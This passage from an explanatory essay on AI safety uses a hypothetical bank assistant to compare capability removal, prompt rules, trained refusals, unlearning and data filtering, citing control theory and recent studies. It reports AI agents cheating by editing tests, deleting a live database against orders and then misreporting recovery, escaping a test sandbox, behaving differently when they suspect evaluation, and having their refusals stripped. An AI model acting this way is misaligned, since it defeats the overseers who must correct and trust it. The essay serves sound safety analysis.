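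They add that few regulators would accept the second claim by itself. People would also want to know how bad things could get in the other 10% of cases, and the invented numbers show why. Over 1,000 attempts, the rule fails once on average. There is a 5% chance that the inability is false. If it is, and the system misuses its hidden ability every time, it fails 1,000 times, so the expected number of failures is 50. Relying on the inability is therefore much less likely to lead to any failures, but the expected number is higher.

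Which figure matters depends on the harm. If a single failure would be catastrophic, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the chance of at least one failure matters most. For unwanted refunds, the total is more relevant, although somebody would presumably notice long before the thousandth refund. A limit that fails every time is easier to notice than one that fails once in 1,000.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that the bank's prompt contains a gap, that the gap causes a failure in 5% of attempts, and that the rule otherwise never fails. The average failure rate is still one in 1,000, but the chance of at least one failure now levels off at 2%, so the rule is safer than the inability at any number of attempts. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes the general point that when failures cluster, a long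 run without a failure can be more likely than a calculation assuming independence suggests.

Failures of AI agents do cluster. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code from the last. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed 16% of the chains and all ten completed another 16%. If the failures had been independent, fewer than one chain would be expected to produce such unanimous results. Yet the risk of failure still grew with the length of the chain. The failure rate per request, between 3% and 6%, did not fall as a chain went on, and compounding it over 20 requests matched how often agents completed a chain without any failure. These failures were programming mistakes, not broken rules, so they show only that failures can cluster on the same chains and still compound over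 a long run.

If failures cluster in a few queries, a bank's honest customers are less likely to trigger them, but a thief will look for them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate failure probability for each query instead of a single failure rate. They found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and that the highest probability rises fairly predictably as the number of queries grows. From 900 queries they could forecast the risk at 90,000, usually to within a factor of ten. A test of a few hundred prompts can therefore miss a dangerous prompt that occurs once in 50,000.

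A company can use both limits. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied a design like the one at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, too complex to be presumed faultless. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that it might be faultless. If we know the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand and the chance that the simple one is imperfect, the chance that both fail on that demand is at most the product of the two. With the invented figures for the rule and the inability, that upper bound is one in 20,000.

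Multiplying the failure rates of two rules that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would be wrong, because some demands are harder to refuse than others, and a prompt that gets past one rule is more likely than average to get past the other. The calculation also assumes that demands arrive at random, but thieves' demands do not. Finally, it depends on the backup being simple enough for people to check, and it is much easier to check that a transfer function is missing than that a model with billions of weights lacks a skill.

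### Where the premises hold

An instruction not to use a capability leaves the capability in place by definition, and so does a trained refusal. It is almost as certain that a search will find nothing if the capability is absent, provided that "absent" covers every route to the harmful outcome. Deleting the refund function does not meet that condition if the harm is giving away money. Most disagreement about this premise is about whether a particular inability is genuine and how much it covers.

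The premise that something can overcome the instruction holds for almost any language model that accepts free text. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts a model nearly always refuses still work occasionally if repeated often enough. The premise can fail in a small, closed domain. If a bank's assistant only chooses among five fixed replies and customers can only press one of ten buttons, the bank can test every combination, and a rule that passes is as good as removing the capability, as long as nobody changes the system.

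Whether anything is searching for a way around the rule varies most from case to case. Thieves search, and so does an agent that earns more by breaking a rule than by keeping it. A model that misreads an account number isn't searching, so the argument has to rely on the number of attempts. That number is large enough for an assistant with a million conversations a month. But suppose a bank uses a model to review 40 large loans a year, each under a rule that fails independently once in 1,000 times. The chance of a failure that year is about 4%, so replacing the rule with a supposed inability that has a 5% chance of not being real could make the bank slightly less safe.

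## The objection that safety should not depend on what a system cannot do

Yudkowsky argues that designers should not rely on a system's inability to do harm, though his work on unblocked strategies also gives them reason to distrust rules. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an Arbital entry last updated in April 2016, he asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the system would then do harm, he considers its design already faulty, because only ignorance and weakness are stopping it from hurting people now.

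The system can pass either by using unlimited power well or by failing safely, for instance by detecting that something strange has happened, suspending itself and waiting for a person.

The test reverses the usual ranking of the bank's two assistants, and adding a single capability is enough to show why. Suppose someone connects build A to a transfer function without telling anyone. Nobody has trained or told build A to refuse payments to strangers, because it couldn't make any, so it would probably do what a thief asked. Build B has always had the function and has a rule for this case. It may break the rule, but its safety doesn't depend on lacking the function.

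### Why a weak system can have a faulty design

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that nobody can be confident about the upper limit of an advanced agent's powers. His example is a plan in which programmers watch an AI for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. The plan depends on no gain coming faster than the programmers can react. He would rather have the AI pause itself whenever it acquires an ability that nobody has approved, even if sudden gains seem improbable and none has ever happened.

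The force of this objection depends on the system. A bank can be very sure that build A won't acquire a transfer function on its own. Developers of the strongest agents have less reason to be confident, since in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

He also argues that a predictable failure in an extreme case exposes a more general flaw. Suppose NASA discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and make the engines explode. Its engineers would call this a major bug even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because software that fails in that case is evidently handling some broader class of cases incorrectly.

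The analogy is imperfect because planets do occasionally line up, whereas no system will ever become omnipotent. Every bridge would collapse under an unlimited load, and nobody considers that a design flaw. Engineers work out how much the bridge can carry and post the limit. But a bridge does nothing to increase its own load, whereas an agent that searches for ways to reach a goal may find ways to get more power.

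That difference is the basis of a broader rule in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, that the people running an advanced AI and the AI itself should by design never come into conflict. If the operators don't want the AI to act on the internet, they should first work out how to build one that wouldn't try to, even if it had access. Then they should leave it disconnected anyway, as a fallback. Nuclear engineers similarly design a reactor to run without melting its core, and put a concrete shell around it in case the core melts anyway.

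The principle challenges the argument for inability, which relies on an adversary's search finding nothing. When the adversary is the AI, Yudkowsky thinks its makers have already made a mistake by running a search for ways to hurt them, even if it finds nothing. They can count on the search to fail only if they have thought of every kind of strategy the AI might consider. An AI with no network connection might produce mobile phone signals through the pattern in which it reads its own memory. Designers can block that route, but not the ones nobody has thought of.

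### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways of getting good results from an advanced AI, using an internet connection as the example. A directed AI uses the connection to do good, because it wants to and understands well enough which actions turn out well. A limited AI does nothing with the connection, because its programmers have not yet approved the internet as something for it to think about. Programmers who oppose an AI assume that it would misuse the internet, so they try to stop it, for instance by disconnecting it and enclosing its processors in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

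The word "limited" is misleading here, because a limited AI may be able to use the connection but is disposed to stay out of any domain not on an allowlist. Yudkowsky wants designers to rely on directing and limiting, and to add opposition only as a backup.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) divides methods of controlling an AI system into capability control, which restricts what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. Capability control includes boxing, which confines a system to a few approved channels, and stunting, which limits its intellectual faculties or its access to information. Motivation selection includes direct specification, in which designers write down rules or values, and domesticity, in which they give the system a goal of keeping its activities small in scale.

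The limits on the bank's assistants fit into the two schemes roughly like this:

| Limit | Directing, limiting or opposing? | Capability control or motivation selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent capability | Opposing, if the system would do harm once it had the skill | Capability control, by stunting |
| Withheld access | Opposing | Capability control, by boxing |
| Trained refusal | Limiting, or directing if the model weighs the consequences | Motivation selection |
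| Instruction | An attempt at limiting or directing | Motivation selection, by direct specification |

The idea of opposition between a system and its limits fits absent capability worst, because it assumes that the system would act wrongly if it could. A model that knows nothing about pathogens may have no inclination to make one. Like a limited AI, it does no thinking about pathogens. But if someone pasted a virology textbook into its prompt, it would start reading, whereas a limited AI would wait for approval before using the book.

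Instructions don't fit the idea of limiting well either. Build B's ban on payments to strangers is one entry on a blocklist, while limiting requires an allowlist. The model also has to think about investments to recognise a request for investment advice, so it can't stay out of that domain entirely. And writing an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will have the intended disposition.

Bostrom's distinction between capability control and motivation selection is not entirely clear. He counts incentives as capability control, although an AI that behaves well to earn a reward is still able to misbehave. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for IEET, a technology ethics institute, found this confusing because incentives seem to overlap with motivation selection. *Option control*, a later essay on superintelligence, avoids some of this problem by starting from an agent's options,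 which depend on both its capabilities and its environment. This separates lacking a capability from being denied access, whereas Bostrom's "stunting" covers both limited intelligence and limited information.

### Why Bostrom thought capability control was temporary

Designers who stunt an AI by running it on slow hardware or giving it little memory may still leave it clever enough to work out how to make itself more intelligent. If they stunt it further, it becomes what Bostrom calls "just another piece of dumb software". He grants that such a system is certainly safe, but he worries that somebody else will build a dangerous one a little later.

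Restricting information is no easier. Even if designers gave a system with superhuman general intelligence only facts about peptide chemistry, Bostrom thinks it could infer a great deal from which facts they had included and left out, such as what instruments human scientists have, how people make them, and what sort of minds designed the studies.

Boxing involves a similar trade-off. A perfectly isolated AI would be useless because it would have no effect on the world. Limiting it to yes or no answers would make it harder for the AI to manipulate the people questioning it, but would also make it less helpful. Even watching it lets information out, because an AI that expects to be watched can choose its behaviour to influence the people watching.

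Bostrom concludes that capability control is "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". Unless people plan to keep a superintelligence confined forever, they will eventually have to shape its goals. He still sees a use for boxing in the meantime, because it is easy to do, works alongside most other methods and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway, although it may make people overconfident. He suggests combining it with domesticity, so that the AI is both unable and unmotivated to escape.

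*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on the chapter, agrees that boxing and stunting mostly delay the problem, and that an unconstrained AI could overtake a constrained one. But it adds that this view may be too pessimistic, since an AI controlled this way might help people reach a more stable situation.

The dilemma has much less force for a bank. Simple software is all the bank needs to answer questions about balances and opening hours, so it loses little by accepting the limits. But Build A's inability to make transfers may still prove temporary, because the bank may add that function to please its customers without ever having asked how the model behaves when a thief is talking to it.

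### How large a gap in power to plan for

Commenters on the omnipotence test disagree about how much a designer must plan for. The first, almost certainly Paul Christiano, considers an AI made of many interacting parts, or a world with many AI systems, and asks whether the design must remain safe if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. A later commenter calls him Paul, and Christiano was commenting on other Arbital entries around that time (Christiano, 2015).

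Christiano thought such a guarantee would be nice to have but ambitious. He did not expect large gaps in power to open up during normal operation without the AI systems noticing, so he thought whether to design for such gaps depended on how plausible they were, which is an empirical question. He also anticipated the objection that if a design fails when the gap is large enough, it is unclear why anyone should trust the real gap to be small enough. He did not find this compelling where people can say fairly precisely how small the gap needs to be.

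A commenter, probably Yudkowsky, replied that a system is badly designed if it behaves unsafely when one part gets too far ahead of another. He argued that the system should detect the gap and then limit the stronger part or suspend itself. He asked what mechanism would keep Christiano's system safe if such a gap opened. A third commenter answered that Christiano had claimed only that the situation was unlikely, not that the system would be safe in it.

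Large gaps in capability can do damage. MIRI, a research institute that works on AI alignment, describes a deliberately simple agent in which one part forms beliefs about the world and another uses those beliefs to judge how well the agent is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, fooling the first part may be easier for it than doing well. A bank that used a small model to check a large one's work would depend on a similar balance.

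Christiano's position seems more reasonable where someone can measure the gap and will keep doing so. A bank that replaces its large model every few months but leaves the small checking model unchanged has stopped measuring it.

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, later made a milder version of this demand. In *Robustness to scale*, he writes that a proposal for safe AI should ideally not depend on the system "not being too powerful". But he accepts that this is very difficult, and that people may have to use systems that don't meet the standard and be careful not to push them too far. If so, they should at least realise that they are relying on the system's limits. A bank could meet this last requirement by recording that build A is safe only while it has no transfer function.

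### Systems that do not search

The omnipotence test covers agents meant to act in the rich real world, and the non-adversarial principle treats an AI as a search for strategies. Many AI systems don't fit these descriptions. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of very advanced AI have typically pictured a single rational mind pursuing goals, while actual progress has produced intelligent systems quite unlike minds.

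A small classifier that labels card payments as normal or suspicious would label them more accurately if it somehow knew every fact in the world. It doesn't rank outcomes or look for ways to reach them, so it would have no use for unlimited power and has no hidden hostility for the test to reveal.

Giving such a system more power can still make it more dangerous. If the bank lets the classifier freeze accounts automatically, each false alarm locks a customer out of their money. So a designer should ask what would happen if the system could do more, but the danger comes from its errors rather than from attempts to get around its limits.

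Build A is somewhere in between. It writes what a staff member would probably have written, and it may never plan anything. But it started as a general pretrained model, and a programmer could run it in a loop, give it a goal and ask it to choose the next step. If the bank did that, the bank could no longer answer the objection by pointing out that build A doesn't search.

### Users who do

The test is about what an AI would do with more power, but in misuse the user is the one looking for a way to do harm. Inability protects against misuse in a way that good motives can't fully match. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) describes the aim of capability control as making an AI unable to threaten people, whatever its motivations. That inability would protect people equally well whatever the user's motivations.

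Assuming omniscience would hide the problem of misuse. An all-knowing build B would recognise every thief and refuse to pay, so it could pass the omnipotence test while the real build B, which has only the information callers give it, gives money away. Garrabrant also argues in his essay for designs that don't depend on a system being sufficiently powerful, or that at least fail gracefully when it isn't. Unlike build A's missing function, build B's rule against paying strangers depends on the model being able to notice a fraud.

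The contrast is sharper for open-weight models. A limited AI waits for its programmers to approve a new domain, but anyone who downloads the weights can give that approval instead, or train away the disposition to wait for it, much as Wallace and colleagues trained away gpt-oss's refusals. If a model lacks the knowledge needed to help make a pathogen, whoever downloads it has to supply that knowledge, which may be expensive.

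### Which systems the objection reaches

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against a system that plans, acts in an open-ended setting and has capabilities its makers can't measure well. More training or a new tool may give such a system an ability that its makers had found it lacked. If they also expect it to look for ways around their restrictions, they should treat that as a fault to fix, even while the restrictions hold.

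But the objection doesn't provide a better guarantee. Arbital's entry on the non-adversarial principle calls implementing the principle a major open problem, and uses a shutdown button to show why. In this example, the nearest unblocked strategy problem recurs within the AI's motives. Suppose an AI's goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do once somebody has switched it off. If programmers make it want the button to exist, it will still want nobody to press it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people wish to press it, it will want people not to wish that. If they make it shut down when somebody presses the button, it may first build another agent to get the coffee.

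Stopping the AI from thinking about the button may not work either, since any accurate picture of its surroundings includes the button. So for the most capable agents, developers can't be sure that the agent lacks a capability, and they don't know how to guarantee its disposition. Yudkowsky sensibly recommends using both, with the disposition as the main defence.

The objection hardly applies to the payment classifier or to build A in its current form. It also does not weaken the case for removing knowledge of pathogens from a model that strangers can download, because the adversary in that case is a person, and designers cannot choose a person's motives.

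The bank could still run a modest version of the test before launch by connecting build A to a dummy transfer function that moves no real money and having staff pose as thieves. If the model makes the transfers they request, the bank will know that the missing function is its only protection against theft, and that it needs another safeguard before anyone connects a real transfer function.

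## How well instructions and trained refusals hold

Build B's limits are only as reliable as the model is at following them. People can set these limits at three levels. An operator can write a rule into the prompt, and a developer can train the model to refuse certain requests. A developer can also try to instil broader values, such as honesty, in the hope that the model will behave well in situations nobody listed. Published failure rates range from under 1% to over 90%, partly because some tests stated a rule and others left the model to work out what it shouldn't do.

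### Rules in the prompt

Training makes models give extra weight to the operator's instructions, but the user's pleas, the files an agent opens and hints about how its work will be judged also influence what it does. Long conversations weaken an instruction further, because it becomes a small and distant part of the text. Some agent software also replaces older text with a summary once a conversation exceeds what the model can process, and if the summary omits the instruction, the model no longer sees it.

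In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues gave coding models tests they could pass only by cheating. A strict prompt almost ended GPT-5's cheating on the simpler tasks, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the same prompt. So a bank can't assume that a prompt it has tested on one model will work on another.

On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time even when the prompt was strictly worded. More than 79% of the Claude models' cheats on those tasks consisted of editing the tests, which the prompt forbade. Together, these figures imply disobedience in about two of every five attempts.

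When the models could end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the harder tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1 improved much less. Similarly, Build B's prompt could forbid paying strangers and also tell it to refer any such request to a member of staff.

Coding may be a special case, since developers train models heavily on tasks with automatic tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a customer service agent had to give each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a sales agent could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. An instruction forbidding the specific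 exploit reduced the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The instruction nearly eliminated invalid sales but had a much smaller effect on coding tasks with a faulty test.

The people who wrote these prohibitions knew exactly which exploit was available, which is rarely true of real-world rules. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect those rules to be less specific and less effective. The bank can explicitly forbid payments to strangers, for example, but it probably won't think to forbid adding a customer's landlord as a second account holder.

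In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five newer models on tasks that required finding a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each task had a defined scope and a set of rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but all five tried to in at least some runs. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with attempts in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%.

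AISI counted any action outside the task's scope as well as breaches of an explicit rule, so the rate for explicit rules alone may be lower, though its automated monitor may also have missed some attempts. In some cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it, so a clearer rule would probably not have helped. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so a bank can't find out about breaches just by asking the model.

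Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, report much higher figures, but the models they tested were mostly not disobeying an order. They gave 13 models 716 tasks in realistic software projects. Some projects had malicious instructions hidden in files, and others offered a risky shortcut. In 241 tasks, something in the project's files, such as a comment, showed that the user's request would be unsafe to carry out. The prompt did not state this as a rule, so the model had to find the evidence itself.

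Each model did harm in between 54.7% and 84.7% of its runs, excluding those in which it achieved nothing. Across all models, the rate was 82.5% on tasks with warnings in the files. Every task contained a hazard, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. But they do matter to a bank that keeps its rules in policy documents for the agent to look up.

SABER also provides some evidence that incompetence limits harm. DeepSeek-V3 failed or refused unnecessarily in 26.1% of its runs, while its successor, V3.2, did so in only 13.8%. The share of all runs that were harmful rose from about 54% to 69%. Roughly nine of those fifteen percentage points come from fewer failures and unnecessary refusals, and the rest from V3.2 doing harm more often in its other runs.

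Such failures also happen outside the laboratory. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent repeatedly, sometimes in capitals, to do nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. Instead of relying on a firmer instruction, the company began separating development databases from live ones so that an agent working on the code could not reach the real data.

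Other users have complained of similar losses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of public posts, lists 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, 622 of them involving destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

### Trained refusals

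Because a trained refusal is in the weights, it can work even when the prompt contains no instruction on the subject. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests to decline, or by rewarding it for declining them, and the model has to generalise to requests it has never seen. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) consider it a weakness that such training depends on context, because people can present a harmful request as an educational one.

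*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares two requests to o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material. The model refused the request that sounded malicious and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise. Refusal training had trained o3 to refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which users can change by rewording the request.

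A pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, found the same weakness across many developers' models. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. Each request was a single question with no second try after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably get more help. Changing only the stated purpose, from causing harm to doing research, raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%.

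Refusal rates also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and planning, topics that developers had presumably worried about less. In 15% of responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it.

Trained refusals give almost no protection once outsiders have a model's weights. Removing refusals can cost less than $200, even for a model with 70 billion weights. The pilot included two models whose refusals third parties had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

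OpenAI's remedy for the first of these weaknesses, which it used in GPT-5, is to train the model on the safety of its answer instead of the user's intent. During training, each response earns a reward $r$ that multiplies a score for helpfulness, $h$, by a score for safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \times s$$

A detailed but dangerous answer has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but gets little reward because it is unhelpful. For a borderline request, the model gets the most reward by giving a general answer without the dangerous details or by suggesting a safe alternative.

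Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the method of safety training. Human reviewers, who didn't know which was which, rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained one. The reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The gain in safety was small, and the new model did slightly worse in automated grading on openly malicious requests. Its failures were milder, however, and it gave a third fewer responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe.

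The released models differed more. On requests related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so this gap can't all be attributed to the new training.

Newer models resist attacks fairly well on the subjects that developers guard most closely. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt to get round a model's safeguards succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, it is 2.9% and 6.2%. These low rates are more impressive because Gray Swan used deliberate attacks, while the terrorism pilot asked plain questions. The rates may reflect filters outside the model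 as well as trained refusals.

### Values instilled by training

Rules and refusals tend to cover the cases their authors anticipated, and developers hope that values will cover the rest. A model with a robust disposition to protect customers would not give a landlord access to a tenant's account, even if nobody had mentioned that possibility. But values can also conflict with a rule. When Claude Opus 4.5 got around the airline's ban on changing flights, it was helping the passengers, and developers train models to be helpful.

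Gray Swan's test of cheating, which gives agents 25 scenarios in which they could take a shortcut, comes close to measuring disposition alone. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter said that people want to know there is reasonable alignment "by default", so the results are better evidence of a model's habits than of its obedience to a stated rule.

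The cheating rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates are imprecise (the 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anything from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the spread is far too wide to be chance. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal.

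Training for one purpose can also make behaviour worse elsewhere. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was largest in coding, which was part of the training, but it also appeared in settings unrelated to code.

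Other agents' behavior may matter even more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents, using six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem with no record of anyone else's work. The cheating rate there was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

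Vaid's agents may not have been disobeying, since in at least one experiment they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. But the results suggest that a single agent's low cheating rate may not carry over to a team.

The most encouraging evidence about values comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested how older Claude models behaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score but made no difference in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test almost to zero. Models also improved when trained on stories about AI systems behaving well, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and the reasons for them. Learning why an act is wrong seems to help a model in unfamiliar situations more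 than learning the right responses to familiar ones.

Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, is less hopeful. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He adds that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training didn't transfer. An interpretability team has some reason to stress the limits of training, but Lindsey's judgement is more recent and covers more than one set of experiments. A deployer would be unwise to assume that a model's values will guide it well in situations the prompt doesn't cover.

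### What failure rate to assume

Researchers measured most of these rates in situations designed to tempt or mislead a model. To estimate an overall rate, a deployer has to multiply the failure rate in such situations by how often they arise. Suppose one in 500 of build B's conversations gives it some reason to pay a stranger, and it breaks the rule in 5% of those conversations. The overall rate is one in 10,000, which still means about 100 forbidden payments in a month with a million conversations.

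If the bank uses one of the better current models, states the rule in the prompt and gives the model a permitted alternative, it can reasonably start by assuming that the rule will fail 5% of the time through mistakes and specification gaming. That figure is between the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test and the rates AISI found under stated rules. Neither involved a bank, so the bank should replace the figure with its own measurements as soon as it can. If the model has no honest way to succeed, or has to find the rule in a document, the bank should assume that the rule will fail about half the time.

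A per-attempt success rate is less useful for judging misuse, because attackers choose their attempts and can repeat them. At 1.4% per attempt, 50 independent tries give roughly even odds of success. Success also depends on skill. Gray Swan, which pays members of the public to attack models, reports 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people on its tracker. Only 1,179 people succeeded, but they averaged more than 130 successes each. Refusals therefore stop most people, and an operator can stop more by limiting attempts and closing suspicious accounts. But if the forbidden act is valuable enough to attract skilled attackers, the operator should assume that someone will succeed. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it should also assume that someone will remove the model's refusals.

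None of these figures can be used to estimate how often a model that knowingly works against its operator would misbehave, because such a model might behave well whenever it detected a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models occasionally wrote that they might be under evaluation. They also cite Anthropic research in which suppressing such suspicions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it more likely to misbehave in some cases.

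The bank could probably accept a prompt rule as its main protection against investment advice, since staff can often correct a stray recommendation before the customer loses much. Payments are harder to reverse, and with a hundred forbidden ones a month, build B would need another safeguard between the model and customers' money.

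## Removing a capability from a model

Trained refusals fail against anyone who holds the weights, because the weights still contain the withheld knowledge. Some developers therefore try to remove the knowledge itself. This is harder than deleting a transfer function, which takes an engineer minutes, because the weights that store what a model has learned about viruses also store much of what it has learned about everything else.

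Developers can train a finished model to lose the knowledge behind a capability, or keep the relevant text out of a model's training data. They can also collect the knowledge in one part of the network and delete that part, or train a new model to copy one that no longer shows the knowledge.

Researchers usually test whether any of these methods removes knowledge or only suppresses it by trying to teach the knowledge back. An adult who claims to have forgotten their school French will probably relearn it faster than a beginner learns it. Similarly, if a treated model learns a subject much faster than a model that never studied it, the treated model's weights still held some knowledge of it. Researchers measure the speed in fine-tuning steps (single adjustments of the weights) or in tokens (the fragments of text a model processes).

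### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a trained model and two collections of text, one on the subject to forget and one on everything the model should keep. Ordinary training makes the next token in a text more probable. The simplest kind of unlearning, gradient ascent, makes it less probable in the forbidden text while continuing ordinary training on the rest. Another kind trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the network's intermediate calculations in a random direction when the model processes forbidden text, and holds them steady for other text.

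Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much even perfect unlearning could achieve. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they taught both models Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. They got the same result when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction.

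They also trained a network that started from random weights to copy the English-only model. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so copying wasn't why the bilingual model learned it quickly. The bilingual model's weights had kept most of what it needed for Korean, even though its behaviour no longer showed it.

Unlearned knowledge can also come back by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the suppression. A company that downloaded such a model and fine-tuned it on its own documents could restore the knowledge without meaning to.

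Unlearning therefore suppresses a capability rather than removing it. That may be enough when users can only send prompts, since circuit breaking held up about as well as filtering against the prompt-based attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried. It is much less useful for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Keeping documents out of training

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, starts from the idea that a model can't reveal what it never learned. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and, for the others, first removed documents that might teach the biology behind biological weapons.

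Their filter had up to two stages. Another language model compiled a list of telling terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and the filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, a model trained to sort documents into hazardous and harmless, and restored those it classed as harmless. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

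A model can beat chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, which made it hard to measure whether the knowledge was missing. The researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for dangerous knowledge without containing any. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a fill-in version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. For this version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored at about chance level on the fill-in questions, and their scores on unrelated subjects showed no apparent decline.

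The researchers then tried to teach the knowledge back, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, often within a few dozen. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles had undone circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

One kind of attack, in which the researchers directly altered the numbers inside the network, did better. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their fill-in scores. The researchers suspect that it taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than any biology.

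The researchers also tried adding documents with false information about the subject to the filtered training text. This worked less well than filtering alone, and often increased the models' scores. The false documents were still full of biological language, which may have helped the models guess.

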